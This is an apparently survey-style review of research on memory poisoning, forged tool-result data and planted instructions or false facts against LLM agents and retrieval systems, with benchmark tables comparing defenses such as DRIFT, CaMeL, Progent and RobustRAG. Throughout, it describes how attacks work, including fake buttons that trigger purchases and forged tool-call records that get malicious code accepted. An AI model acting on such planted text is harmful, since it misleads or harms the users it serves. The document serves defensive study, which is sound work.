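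The researchers compared five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, and Graphiti keeps a network of people, things and the relations between them. Mem0 stores extracted facts, while Memora stores facts linked to the conversations they came from. Letta has several layers of memory, including a core that is always in the context. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one kind of work. The final column uses text that another model had improved through practice on similar tasks.

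| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | With improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Systems that reduce conversations to facts seem to lose some commands. Mem0 often failed to save the planted text. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returned only facts about relations, which left out the command. A false fact would probably survive this processing better than a command, although MemoryDojo didn't test that.

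The agent can later retrieve either the original note, which is called persistence, or a newer note that also contains the attacker's message, which is called propagation. For example, an agent might retrieve the command to send $10, carry it out, and save a record of the payment. Its memory then contains both the original command and an apparent precedent for following it.

With the unimproved text in A-MEM, 60% of the sessions that retrieved planted text found only the original, 8% found only later notes, and 32% found both. Improving the text made it spread to later notes more often in all five systems. In Letta, the share of sessions retrieving planted text that retrieved at least one later note rose from 23% to 54%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes with the same message make it look like an established requirement.

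An attack can also succeed more often in later sessions than in the one where it arrives. With the improved text in A-MEM, the attack succeeded in 19% of the sessions where the agent first read the text and in 44% of later tasks. A benchmark that ended after one session would have missed most of the damage.

When the researchers mixed different kinds of work in the same sequence, the attack weakened over time in four of the systems. In Letta, however, the attack's success rate stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions, probably because the planted text had reached the core memory, which is always in the context.

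### How ordinary memories dilute an attack

Earlier attacks needed more direct access to the agent. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. MINJA (2025) needed only an ordinary user account, but the agent's users all had to share one memory. The attacker's questions led the agent to save misleading notes that it later used to answer other people. In reported tests, MINJA planted its notes more than 95% of the time and produced the wrong answer more than 70% of the time on most data sets.

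Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker planted notes instructing the agent to use one patient's record in place of another's. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. When it already held six legitimate notes, two of them about the patient in question, the rate fell to about 6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 53% to zero. The legitimate notes resembled the later questions more closely, so the agent tended to retrieve those. On Llama, they also seemed to outweigh the planted notes that the agent did retrieve.

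The protection was weaker when the agent retrieved more notes at a time. With four attack messages and ten retrieved notes instead of three, the rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The experiment was small, with one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, and it used models that were already old.

MemoryDojo found a similar result with a newer model and a much fuller memory. Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. Even with the improved text, the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM and none with Letta. But a low rate per task can still affect many users, since 45% of the runs with Memora included at least one successful attack.

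Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep bad notes out by having a model give each one a trust score before saving it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 notes that reached this stage, including legitimate ones, which left the agent with no memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 notes, all with a perfect trust score, and 54 of them were malicious.

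## Do defenses against planted instructions also stop planted facts?

In MPBench, detectors caught planted commands far more often than planted facts. Two other experiments from 2026 tested both kinds of attack against a wider range of defenses, in agents that act on the text right away. Choi and colleagues found that forged data got past almost every defense at least a fifth of the time, while commands almost never did. Zhang and colleagues found that a defense built to remove planted commands also stopped most attacks on some of the agent's beliefs, but let through most attacks on others.

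The attackers in the two experiments lie about different things. Choi and colleagues' attacker disguises text so that it seems to come from someone else. Zhang and colleagues' attacker writes openly as a buyer, vendor or outside contributor, but makes claims about matters that person has no authority to decide.

### Forged metadata in real products

Like the forged email described earlier, these attacks imitate the punctuation and line breaks that separate items in a tool result. Ordinary software applies the format's rules strictly and still parses the text as one item, but a language model is less strict and may interpret it as two, the second attributed to whatever author the attacker has chosen.

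Choi and colleagues used this weakness against commercial agents in three demonstrations. The first targeted web-browsing agents, which usually give their model a simplified version of the page in which every button has a number. The model picks a number, and the agent's software clicks the matching button. The attacker posts a product review containing text that looks to the model like a button for reading more reviews but has the number of the button that places an order. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent tries to open the rest, and the software buys the product.

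The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission first, but didn't say which button it was about to click. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack also works with Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than those in the paper's main tests. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which labels buttons with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

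The other two demonstrations succeeded against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. One was the forged maintainer's comment described earlier. The user had sensibly told the agent to apply only a fix that a maintainer had suggested, but the forgery made the attacker's command look like one.

In the last demonstration, an outsider proposes a change to a software project, and the user asks the agent to review the change and accept it if it looks good. The description of the change imitates the agent's own record of its tool calls, and falsely shows that the agent has already opened the new code and found something harmless. The agent concludes that it has seen the code, and accepts a malicious change it never read. All three coding agents asked for approval before running commands, but their explanations to the user rested on the same false belief, so a user who relied on those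 explanations would probably have approved.

Choi and colleagues also measured how often models make this mistake, using 157 short tests with questions such as who wrote the first comment. Six models returned the attacker's data in 31% to 43% of attacks on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33% to 100% of attacks on web pages. The imitation didn't need to be exact. On GPT-5.2, attacks on JSON succeeded 36% to 43% of the time, whichever punctuation marks the researchers tried. Attacks on web pages succeeded 20% to 53% of the time with the wrong marks, compared with 100% with the real ones. In JSON, completeness mattered more than punctuation, and attacks with incomplete forged records succeeded only 12% to 20% of the time across the six models.

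This makes the forgeries hard to filter out. When the researchers removed every character that could imitate punctuation, the attacks on JSON succeeded at most 3% of the time. But the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the filter damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text.

### Commands and forgeries in AgentDojo

Choi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.2 on 96 AgentDojo tasks. They used 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction attacks and wrote 108 data attacks. The table shows utility for the four set-ups whose trade-offs they discuss.

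| Defense | How it works | Data attacks that succeeded | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens tool results for injected commands | 50.0% | |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% | |
| IsolateGPT | One agent plans the task and others carry out the steps | 40.7% | |
| Randomization | The software adds a random code to each field name | 28.7% | 83.3% |
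| CaMeL, no policy | The model that chooses tool calls never sees outside text | 25.0% | |
| CaMeL, normal | As above, and the software tracks where values came from | 23.1% | |
| Progent | Rules limit which tools the agent may call and with what values | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | As in the normal version, with tracking of indirect influence too | 0% | 36.5% |

Planted instructions succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time in all of these set-ups. But they succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defense, or in about two of 935 attempts, so the defenses had almost nothing left to prevent. The experiment therefore shows little about how much each defense adds against planted instructions, and it can't show that a defense works well against them but badly against planted facts.

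Planted instructions can still work. The 0.2% figure covers only one model and a standard set of attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) reports 41,824 attacked runs on 19 models, in which a substantial fraction of the planted instructions succeeded. More capable models weren't always more resistant.

GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all the commands but was misled by about half of the forgeries. Choi and colleagues attribute its resistance to commands to training that teaches models to separate instructions from data. If they are right, this training didn't carry over to forged data. That would make sense, because the forgery and the genuine record are both data, and the model has to choose which to trust.

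Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks (35%) and none of the 108 data attacks. These counts are also informative because a detector can flag an attack whether or not the attack would have worked.

AlignmentCheck looks for actions that don't fit the user's request, but an agent acting on forged data is still trying to do what the user asked. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the planted data as the cause in only one of those referrals, so in the other 13 the human would have looked for the wrong problem.

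The table covers only 108 data attacks, so small differences mean little. One more attack succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 than with no defense, and two fewer succeeded against the normal version of CaMeL than against the version without policies. A bug also hurt the normal version's results by sometimes making the software lose track of where a value came from.

### One harmful outcome, six justifications

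The commands and forgeries in Choi and colleagues' experiment aimed at different harms, so some of the gap between their results could come from the harms rather than the method. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the user's task, the attacker, the text's location and the harmful outcome the same within each of their 90 cases. Only the planted text changes, and it targets one of the six decision inputs described earlier, such as the agent's objective or its belief about the current state.

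In every version of the camera dispute, the seller wants the agent to deny the buyer's refund. When the planted text simply told the agent to deny it, all five models ignored the instruction. A claim that the buyer had measured the wrong shutter mode worked on two of the five, and an invented service center report that the camera worked perfectly fooled three.

The cases come from a company's office software (28), an open-source software project (31) and an online marketplace (31). For each case and target, the researchers tried to write three texts, each of which could justify the harmful outcome on its own. They discarded the failures and kept 1,343 texts. They ran each text once per defense on DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The table shows average attack success rates by target, with utility in the last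 column.

| Defense | Objective | Decision rule | Consequences | Available actions | Reading of observations | Current state | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 21.2% | 13.7% | 19.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 12.7% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the request | 6.3% | 10.9% | 7.9% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
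| DRIFT, isolator only | 2.4% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | 2.5% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 12.4% | 18.6% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 8.1% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Attacks on the objective are the closest to ordinary planted instructions. With no defense, they succeeded 15.0% of the time, which was high enough to measure the effect of each defense, unlike in the test on GPT-5.2. Among attacks on the other targets, only those on the decision rule had a clearly higher success rate than attacks on the objective before any defense. The remaining differences from the objective were small enough that the choice of cases could explain them.

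### What DRIFT's isolator removes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed DRIFT, a defense with several parts, to stop planted instructions. One part, the isolator, is a language model that reads each tool result before the agent does and looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request. Separate software then deletes those instructions from the text.

The relative reduction in an attack's success rate is

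(rate without the defense − rate with it) / rate without the defense

For attacks on the objective, the isolator's reduction is (15.0 − 2.4) / 15.0 = 84%. The next table gives the reduction for each target, both for the isolator and for the simpler defense of repeating the user's request after every tool result.

| Target | Reduction from DRIFT's isolator | Reduction from repeating the request |
|---|---|---|
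| Objective | 84% | 58% |
| Decision rule | 75% | 49% |
| Consequences | 80% | 42% |
| Available actions | 79% | 33% |
| Reading of observations | 23% | 40% |
| Current state | 35% | 15% |

The isolator protected the agent from false claims about consequences and available actions almost as well as from outright commands. With the isolator in place, these false claims succeeded at most 1.5 percentage points more often than attacks on the objective, and the uncertainty intervals for both differences included zero. It protected less well against false claims about the current state, which succeeded 9.7 points more often than attacks on the objective (95% interval 5.9 to 14.0), and against false readings of observations, which succeeded 7.2 points more often (3.4 to 11.2).

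So whether the isolator catches planted text doesn't depend only on whether the text targets the agent's goals or its beliefs. In the refund dispute, the claims that a lower refund will trigger a chargeback and that the system can't process one are factual, but they also push the agent toward a particular decision, which is probably why the isolator treats them much like commands. By contrast, the claim that the authorized refund is $1,074.99 and the note that the displayed price leaves out a repair allowance look like ordinary lines in an order file.

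Logs from two of the models support this explanation. The isolator completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those on observations and the current state. When attacks on observations or the current state got through, the agents followed them about as often as with no defense. The isolator damaged legitimate tool results in fewer than 5% of runs and didn't reduce utility.

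Zhang and colleagues tested whether better wording could have hidden the commands just as well. They rewrote each text for up to three rounds to get past a separate detector, which was given only the email, review or other item that contained the attack. Unlike DRIFT's isolator, this detector checked for any suspicious attempt to influence the agent's decisions. The rewriting lowered the share it flagged from 98.9% to 74.3% for attacks on the objective, and from 66.3% to 31.9% for attacks on the current state.

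The rewritten attacks on the current state did no better against DRIFT's isolator than the originals. Their average success rate across the four models in this test fell from 12.2% to 9.8%, while the rate for attacks on the objective rose from 1.7% to 2.4%. Clumsy phrasing therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of attack. However, the rewriting aimed only to evade the separate detector. An attacker who practiced against the isolator and also tried to make the text more persuasive might do considerably better.

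The cases also differ in which attacks they allow. For example, only 54 of the 90 had a usable attack on the agent's available actions. This makes it risky to compare success rates across targets. In the 37 cases that had all six kinds of attack, attacks on the current state succeeded 21.8% of the time with no defense and attacks on the objective 9.4%, a much larger gap than in the full set. The relative reductions are safer to interpret because each compares the same texts with and without the defense.

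### Detectors

Small classifiers such as Prompt Guard 2 do worse than the large models that run DRIFT's isolator. The classifiers' failures sometimes have little to do with whether the planted text is a command or a fact.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined what three of these classifiers respond to. Prompt Guard 2's score rises when text sounds harmful, but barely changes when a document contains an embedded instruction. A harmless-sounding instruction inside an ordinary document scored 0.005. Prompt Guard 2, which caught none of Choi and colleagues' forgeries, would therefore probably miss a politely worded command too.

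Prompt Guard 2 has similar trouble with claims of authority. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of whether it could distinguish professional emails that asserted authority from otherwise similar ones that didn't. On 8,400 emails, it had an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The first version of Prompt Guard scored 0.43.

False alarms also make detectors less useful in practice than their test results suggest. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which concerns where developers set the alarm threshold, detectors at their default settings caught many of AgentDojo's planted instructions but also flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs. With the threshold high enough to keep false alarms to 1%, they missed almost every AgentDojo attack. At the same false-alarm rate, PIGuard still caught nearly every attack in BIPIA, an older benchmark. A detector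 that misses planted facts may therefore also miss most planted instructions at any threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable for a company.

Some detectors can't catch a false statement even in principle. DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction along with the incoming text and raises an alarm if the text causes the model to abandon the instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that a text that only makes a false claim gives the model no reason to abandon the instruction, so DataSentinel raises no alarm. The paper also cites an experiment in which false claims failed without a detector. Thornton (2026) added comments to code saying that someone had already audited it, and the verdicts of eight code-review models didn't change significantly.

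### Marking and reminders

Spotlighting, which marks tool results as data, didn't help against false data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, attacks on the current state succeeded 18.6% of the time without it and 18.9% with it. It helped only a little against commands, whose success rate fell from 15.0% to 12.7%. With spotlighting, the success rate of false readings of observations fell from 10.4% to 5.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose from 9.0% to 11.8% against GLM-5.

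Repeating the user's request worked better, making every kind of attack less successful. This is likely in part because the requests in these cases name the record or policy that should settle the decision. Each repetition reminds the agent where to find the right answer, which helps against both planted instructions and false claims. Repetition helped least against claims about the current state, perhaps because they lead the agent to act as if it already has the answer.

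Zhang and colleagues also tried a system prompt that explained which sources to trust. One rule for the marketplace was that platform policies and verified records outweigh what buyers and sellers claim. Averaged over all the attacks, the success rate fell from 17.0% to 8.9%, and utility was 99.3%. The prompt reduced success by 52% for attacks on the objective, 56% for observations and 38% for the current state, which was more even than the isolator's protection. The researchers warn that this result may be too favorable, since the prompt contains the same rules they used to design the cases. A generic version, which ranked tool results below the user without naming any trusted records, cut the overall rate to only 12.8%.

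A third experiment suggests that marking outside text can fail to reduce successful attacks, or even increase them, when the user leaves important details for the agent to find. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built AgentLure, a benchmark based on requests such as paying the latest electricity bill. Its 320 attacks mix commands woven into relevant documents with invented conditions and false evidence, so it doesn't separate goal attacks from belief attacks as cleanly as Zhang and colleagues' cases do. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time with no defense, 34.7% when special characters marked the outside text, and 33.1% when the prompt told the model to treat that text as data. Repeating the request reduced the rate to 18.8%, but utility fell from 92.5% to 75.0%.

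Weng and colleagues argue that these defenses are based on a misunderstanding of the agent's job. If a user asks the agent to do what Alice asked in her email, an agent that treats the email purely as data can't carry out the request. The agent has to act on some of the text, and a marker around the whole email doesn't show which part.

### Plans and tool policies

The other parts of DRIFT restrict what the agent can do. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner lists the tool calls the task should need and the values each should contain. A validator then compares the agent's calls with this plan. If a call departs from the plan, the validator allows it if it only reads information, and otherwise checks whether it fits the user's request.

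The planner and validator helped against AgentDojo's planted instructions. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, the isolator alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 9.0%, and adding the planner and validator reduced it to 1.4%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding them to the isolator changed the average attack success rate from 6.6% to 7.0% and lowered utility from 98.0% to 88.9%.

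The plan didn't help because it already included the call that the attacker targeted. An agent that has to resolve a refund dispute needs to issue a refund, and no planner can know the correct amount before the agent opens the order record. In the logs that Zhang and colleagues checked, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full version of DRIFT together attempted 57 tool calls containing the attacker's value or decision, and the plan checks blocked 3 of them.

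These cases all involve task tampering, corrupting the outcome of the user's own task without replacing the task. Tampering helps planted commands get past this defense as much as it helps planted lies. An order to refund $1,074.99 and a false claim that $1,074.99 is correct both lead the agent to use the same refund tool, so a plan that allows the tool allows both attacks. Whether the defense works depends on whether the attack needs an unexpected action, not on whether it works through the agent's goal or its beliefs.

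The same problem affects Progent, which checks tool calls against rules about which tools the agent may use and which values it may enter. A language model can write these rules for each request and update them as the agent works (*Progent*, 2025). In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 attacked calls by the same two models. Across all five models, the average attack success rate was 17.0% without Progent and 15.4% with it, while utility fell from 95.3% to 74.9%.

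Part of even that small improvement comes from agents failing to finish their work, since an agent that gets stuck before sending an email can't send the wrong one. In the office cases, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 14.8% to 6.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, from 92.1% to 43.6%. In the software project, where agents completed 89.7% of their ordinary tasks with Progent, attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defense.

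Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SecFid*, describe a similar ambiguity in tests of models. A model that doesn't carry out a planted instruction counts as secure whether it handled the text correctly as data or ignored the text altogether, including parts the user needed. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the MELON defense had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.6%, but its agents completed only 10.9% of the user's tasks under attack.

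Progent did much better in Choi and colleagues' test, where it cut the success rate of forged data from 49.1% to 22.2% while lowering utility by only about five points. It stopped an attack when its rules happened to cover the value the forgery had changed. A rule can cover a value more easily if the user's request states it. According to Weng and colleagues, AgentDojo's tasks generally do, although the December bill is an exception. If a user asks the agent to send $500 to a particular account, a rule can fix both the amount and the account in advance, so the agent can't change either. Such a rule works equally well against planted commands and planted facts.

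When the request leaves the value open, the rules have to depend on what the agent reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could then lead Progent to relax its rules. It also notes that Progent checks tool calls but not the text of the agent's answers, so it would not catch a false summary.

A tool filter doesn't help when the attack uses a tool the task needs. On AgentLure, AgentDojo's filter still cut attack success from 28.8% to 8.8%, but utility fell to 65.0%.

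Weng and colleagues' defense, ARGUS, instead checks the evidence for each action. One model labels suspicious passages in what the agent has read, and the software allows an action only if the remaining text supports it and it stays within the user's request. On AgentLure, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate to 3.8% and kept utility at 87.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 9.8% and 78.9%, but they had to adapt the software to their own agent and used different models, so the comparison isn't exact. ARGUS also depends on recognizing which passages are suspicious, and a plausible entry about the current state has few signs that would mark it as suspicious.

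CaMeL, which restricts tool calls according to where their values came from, was the only defense that stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds in both experiments. In its strict version, CaMeL had a utility of 36.5% in Choi and colleagues' test, and agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Random codes

Randomization directly targets forged data. Before the model sees a tool result, the software adds a six-character random code to the name of each field, such as the sender of an email. The model's instructions are to trust only fields with the right code. If the code uses lowercase letters and digits, there are 36⁶ (about 2.2 billion) possibilities, so an attacker who writes the text in advance has almost no chance of guessing it.

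In Choi and colleagues' short tests on JSON, this defense cut the attack success rate from 31–43% to 0–3%. Giving the attacker the correct code hardly changed the result. On web pages, where random codes replaced the numbers on buttons, attacks never worked without the right code but succeeded 60–100% of the time with it. The codes therefore have to stay secret and change often.

In the AgentDojo test, attacks using forged data still succeeded 28.7% of the time. Most of these successful attacks added a fake item to a list that the agent had to process as a whole. For example, a user might ask for the total of recent transactions, and the attacker's text would look like one more transaction. The fake item had no valid code, but the model added it to the total anyway. Ordinary software could have checked the code and discarded the item, but this setup relied on the model to detect the problem.

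Randomization needs no second model and lowered utility by only about three points. But it can only expose text disguised as something else. If a buyer writes under their own name that the listed price leaves out a repair allowance, they haven't forged a field, so the codes would all be correct.

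## Do defenses against planted facts also stop planted instructions?

Researchers who study document search have built their own defenses, mainly against poisoned collections like the ones in PoisonedRAG. In question answering, these defenses mostly work as well against planted instructions as against planted facts, and some work better. These results are less encouraging for agents, because the tests used only instructions to give a wrong answer or refuse to answer, and an agent can do a lot of harm without doing either.

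### Voting on separate answers

When the retrieved passages share one context, a single planted passage can affect everything the model writes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which normally runs the model once for each passage and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer the model writes from it.

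For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose that eight of ten passages lead to the right answer and two lead to the same wrong one. An attacker who replaces two of the good passages changes the vote to 6 to 4, and the right answer still wins. Replacing three makes it 5 to 5. In general, if w passages support the right answer and r support the wrong one, the right answer survives t replacements as long as

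w − t > r + t, or t < (w − r) / 2

An attacker who can only add passages is weaker than one who can also edit existing ones, because new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the two wrong passages ranked ninth and tenth, adding three planted ones would push both out and make the vote 7 to 3.

A simple vote doesn't work for written answers, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops the rare ones. With the settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of ten answers. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. If a single passage claims that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and is dropped. With two such passages, "Fuji"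 would stay, but "Everest" would normally be there too.

Xiang and colleagues also work out which answers an attacker could cause, and they certify a question if all of those answers are correct. With one planted passage among ten, they certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model and the version of RobustRAG. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. It also holds whatever the planted passage contains, so it covers commands as well as false facts.

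The RobustRAG tests included both kinds of attack, on two small models from 2023. With no defense, the models gave the attacker's answer to 66% to 97% of short-answer questions after an injected instruction, and to 37% to 80% after a false passage. With RobustRAG, those ranges were 5% to 15% for instructions and 3% to 15% for false passages. This makes sense because RobustRAG's vote doesn't depend on why one passage led to a bad answer.

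Voting also works when the model doesn't already know the answer. On questions about current events, the two models got 8% and 2% right without documents, but 71% and 64% with the keyword version of RobustRAG. However, voting requires useful passages to outnumber planted ones. When half of the ten passages were planted, the certified share fell to zero.

### Suspicious clusters and the model's own knowledge

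Attackers who plant several passages for one question often generate them with the same model and prompt, so the passages resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose members are unusually similar. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a related filter that runs before retrieval and removes documents too close to the center of their cluster.

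A single planted passage has no cluster to give it away, so TrustRAG adds a second stage. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares that with the documents, and discards material that conflicts or seems irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. Zhou and colleagues tested both stages on the model Mistral Nemo with one planted document. Averaged over three sets of questions, the success rates were:

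| Defense | False fact | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 49% |
| Cluster filter only | 46% | 49% |
| Cluster filter and knowledge check | 12% | 9% |

The knowledge check provided nearly all the protection, and it worked about equally well against planted facts and planted instructions. But the test questions favored it. On one of the three sets, Mistral Nemo answered 70% correctly with no documents and 69% with clean ones, so a defense that ignored every document would have lost no accuracy there. Ignoring documents wouldn't work for private facts, such as the refund a marketplace has authorized.

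### Weighting sources by reliability

Another option is to give some sources more votes than others. In the refund dispute, the order record supports $899.99 and the buyer's evidence file supports $1,074.99, so an equal vote is a tie. If the record gets five votes, the correct amount wins 5 to 1, but the buyer can force another tie by submitting five documents. The weights therefore have to limit each author's total votes, not just the votes per document.

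The weights given to sources also have to rest on something the attacker can't change. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on search rank or timestamps for this reason. Weighting does little against commands if the model reads all the sources together, because a command in a low-weight source still reaches the model in full.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defenses

The largest comparison, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 attacks against seven defenses. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from five retrieved passages. In the false-fact attack and the matching instruction attack, planted text made up nearly all five passages, a much harsher test than one planted passage in ten. The table gives success rates on questions that people had typed into Google.

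| Defense | How it works | False fact | Instruction to give the false answer | Instruction to refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords the question before the search | 62% | 93% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | Software removes text that looks unnatural to a language model | 60% | 94% | 85% |
| Norm filter | Software removes text whose embedding has unusually large values | 61% | 94% | 85% |
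| InstructRAG | The model explains how the passages support its answer | 57% | 41% | 7% |
| AstuteRAG | The model merges the passages with its own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | The model answers from each passage separately | 31% | 28% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | Cluster filter and knowledge check | 5% | 3% | 1% |

On one of the benchmark's five standard question sets, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG barely reduced the success rate of false facts but more than halved that of the matching instructions. On all five sets, InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and RobustRAG cut the instructions' success rate by a larger proportion than the false facts'. This may be because a model that has to justify its answer can use a false passage as a reason for the wrong answer, but a command gives it no reason.

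The last column shows that a defense's success depends on what the instruction asks for. RobustRAG stopped most instructions to give a false answer, but instructions to refuse still succeeded 53% of the time. RobustRAG discards any answer that contains "I don't know", so when most passages lead to a refusal, it probably has very little left to count.

TrustRAG kept attack success rates low, but in many settings its accuracy was more than 20 points below that of an undefended system that nobody was attacking. Zhou and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on clean documents with Mistral Nemo. Zhang, Xin and colleagues traced the loss they saw to TrustRAG's cluster filter, which often removed all five passages even when all were genuine.

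The problem was worst when extra correct texts were added to the collection. One model wrote all of these texts, and each began with the question, so they resembled each other much as planted passages do. With five of these texts added per HotpotQA question, a system under an instruction attack answered 88% of questions correctly with no defense and 59% with TrustRAG. A vote treats agreement between passages as evidence that they are right, while a cluster filter treats close similarity as a sign of an attack. Either can be wrong, because attackers can fake agreement and honest websites copy each other.

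The extra texts were a good defense on their own. On the Google questions, adding five per question cut the success rate of false facts from 62% to 11% and of instructions from 94% to 16%, largely by pushing planted text out of the top five results. A company could add such texts for facts it already knows to be true, but it has the least need for an agent to look those up.

Searching less also worked against both planted facts and planted instructions. FLARE, a search method that wasn't designed as a defense, has the model answer first and retrieves documents only if the model seems unsure. False facts succeeded 11% of the time and instructions 4%, because the model often never read the planted text. This protection doesn't help when an agent's task requires it to read a particular document, such as a bill it has to pay.

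### Self-correction, and an instruction to turn it off

The simplest defense is to ask the model to be skeptical. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared a system prompt that asked only for a short answer with one that asked the model to check the documents for errors and use its real-world knowledge. They report that the second prompt cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%.

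The detailed results for three models, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max, include both kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 87% to 32% for PoisonedRAG's false passages and from 69% to 25% for planted instructions, a relative reduction of about 64% in each case. The skeptical prompt also dropped the request to be brief, so some of the improvement may come from letting the models reason at greater length.

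Dai and colleagues then targeted the model's skepticism by adding an instruction designed to stop it from checking the false passages. The success rate rose above 90%, including on DeepSeek R1 and another reasoning model. The instruction changed how the model decided what to believe, and the model then believed the false passages. A defense that relies on the model's willingness to check facts therefore works only if the model also resists instructions not to check them.

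However, Dai and colleagues gave this attacker an unusual advantage by assuming that a company had installed a retriever from a public website after the attacker had tampered with it. Without that tampering, the planted text would have been hard to get into the results, because an instruction to stop checking has little to do with the user's question and so ranks poorly. They tried three existing methods of raising its rank. Two got it into the results only 34% and 15% of the time. The third always succeeded, but it produced text so unnatural that a model would be likely to detect it.

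Many agents lack the protection that ranking gives a document search system. An agent that opens an email usually reads the whole message, so a sender can put a false claim and an instruction in the same text without needing it to rank in search results. Newer models resist planted instructions far better than the models in this experiment, so combining the two might succeed much less often against them.

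*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of attack in another way. It adds an instruction to the end of the user's question and plants several false passages in the collection. The instruction tells the model to answer a different question, chosen by the attacker, and makes the search more likely to return the false passages. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

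Across three question sets and eight models, combining the instruction with planted passages succeeded 98.1% of the time on average. The instruction alone succeeded 45.8% of the time, and PoisonedRAG, which has to know the question in advance, succeeded 92% of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues say the instruction alone did worse because the search still returned genuine documents, which didn't support the attacker's answer as the planted passages did. The researchers usually planted as many passages as the system retrieves, which could leave a voting defense with no genuine passages to count.

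To change the user's question, an attacker must control something like a browser plug-in or the software that relays requests, which requires more access than writing an email or a web page.

### From answers to actions

All of these experiments scored the text of an answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attacked agents that look up past examples in a memory and reason through a question in several steps. False facts succeeded on 25% to 67% of questions, depending on the model, and instructions on 28% to 93%. But these agents only answered questions, and the researchers didn't test any of the seven defenses on them.

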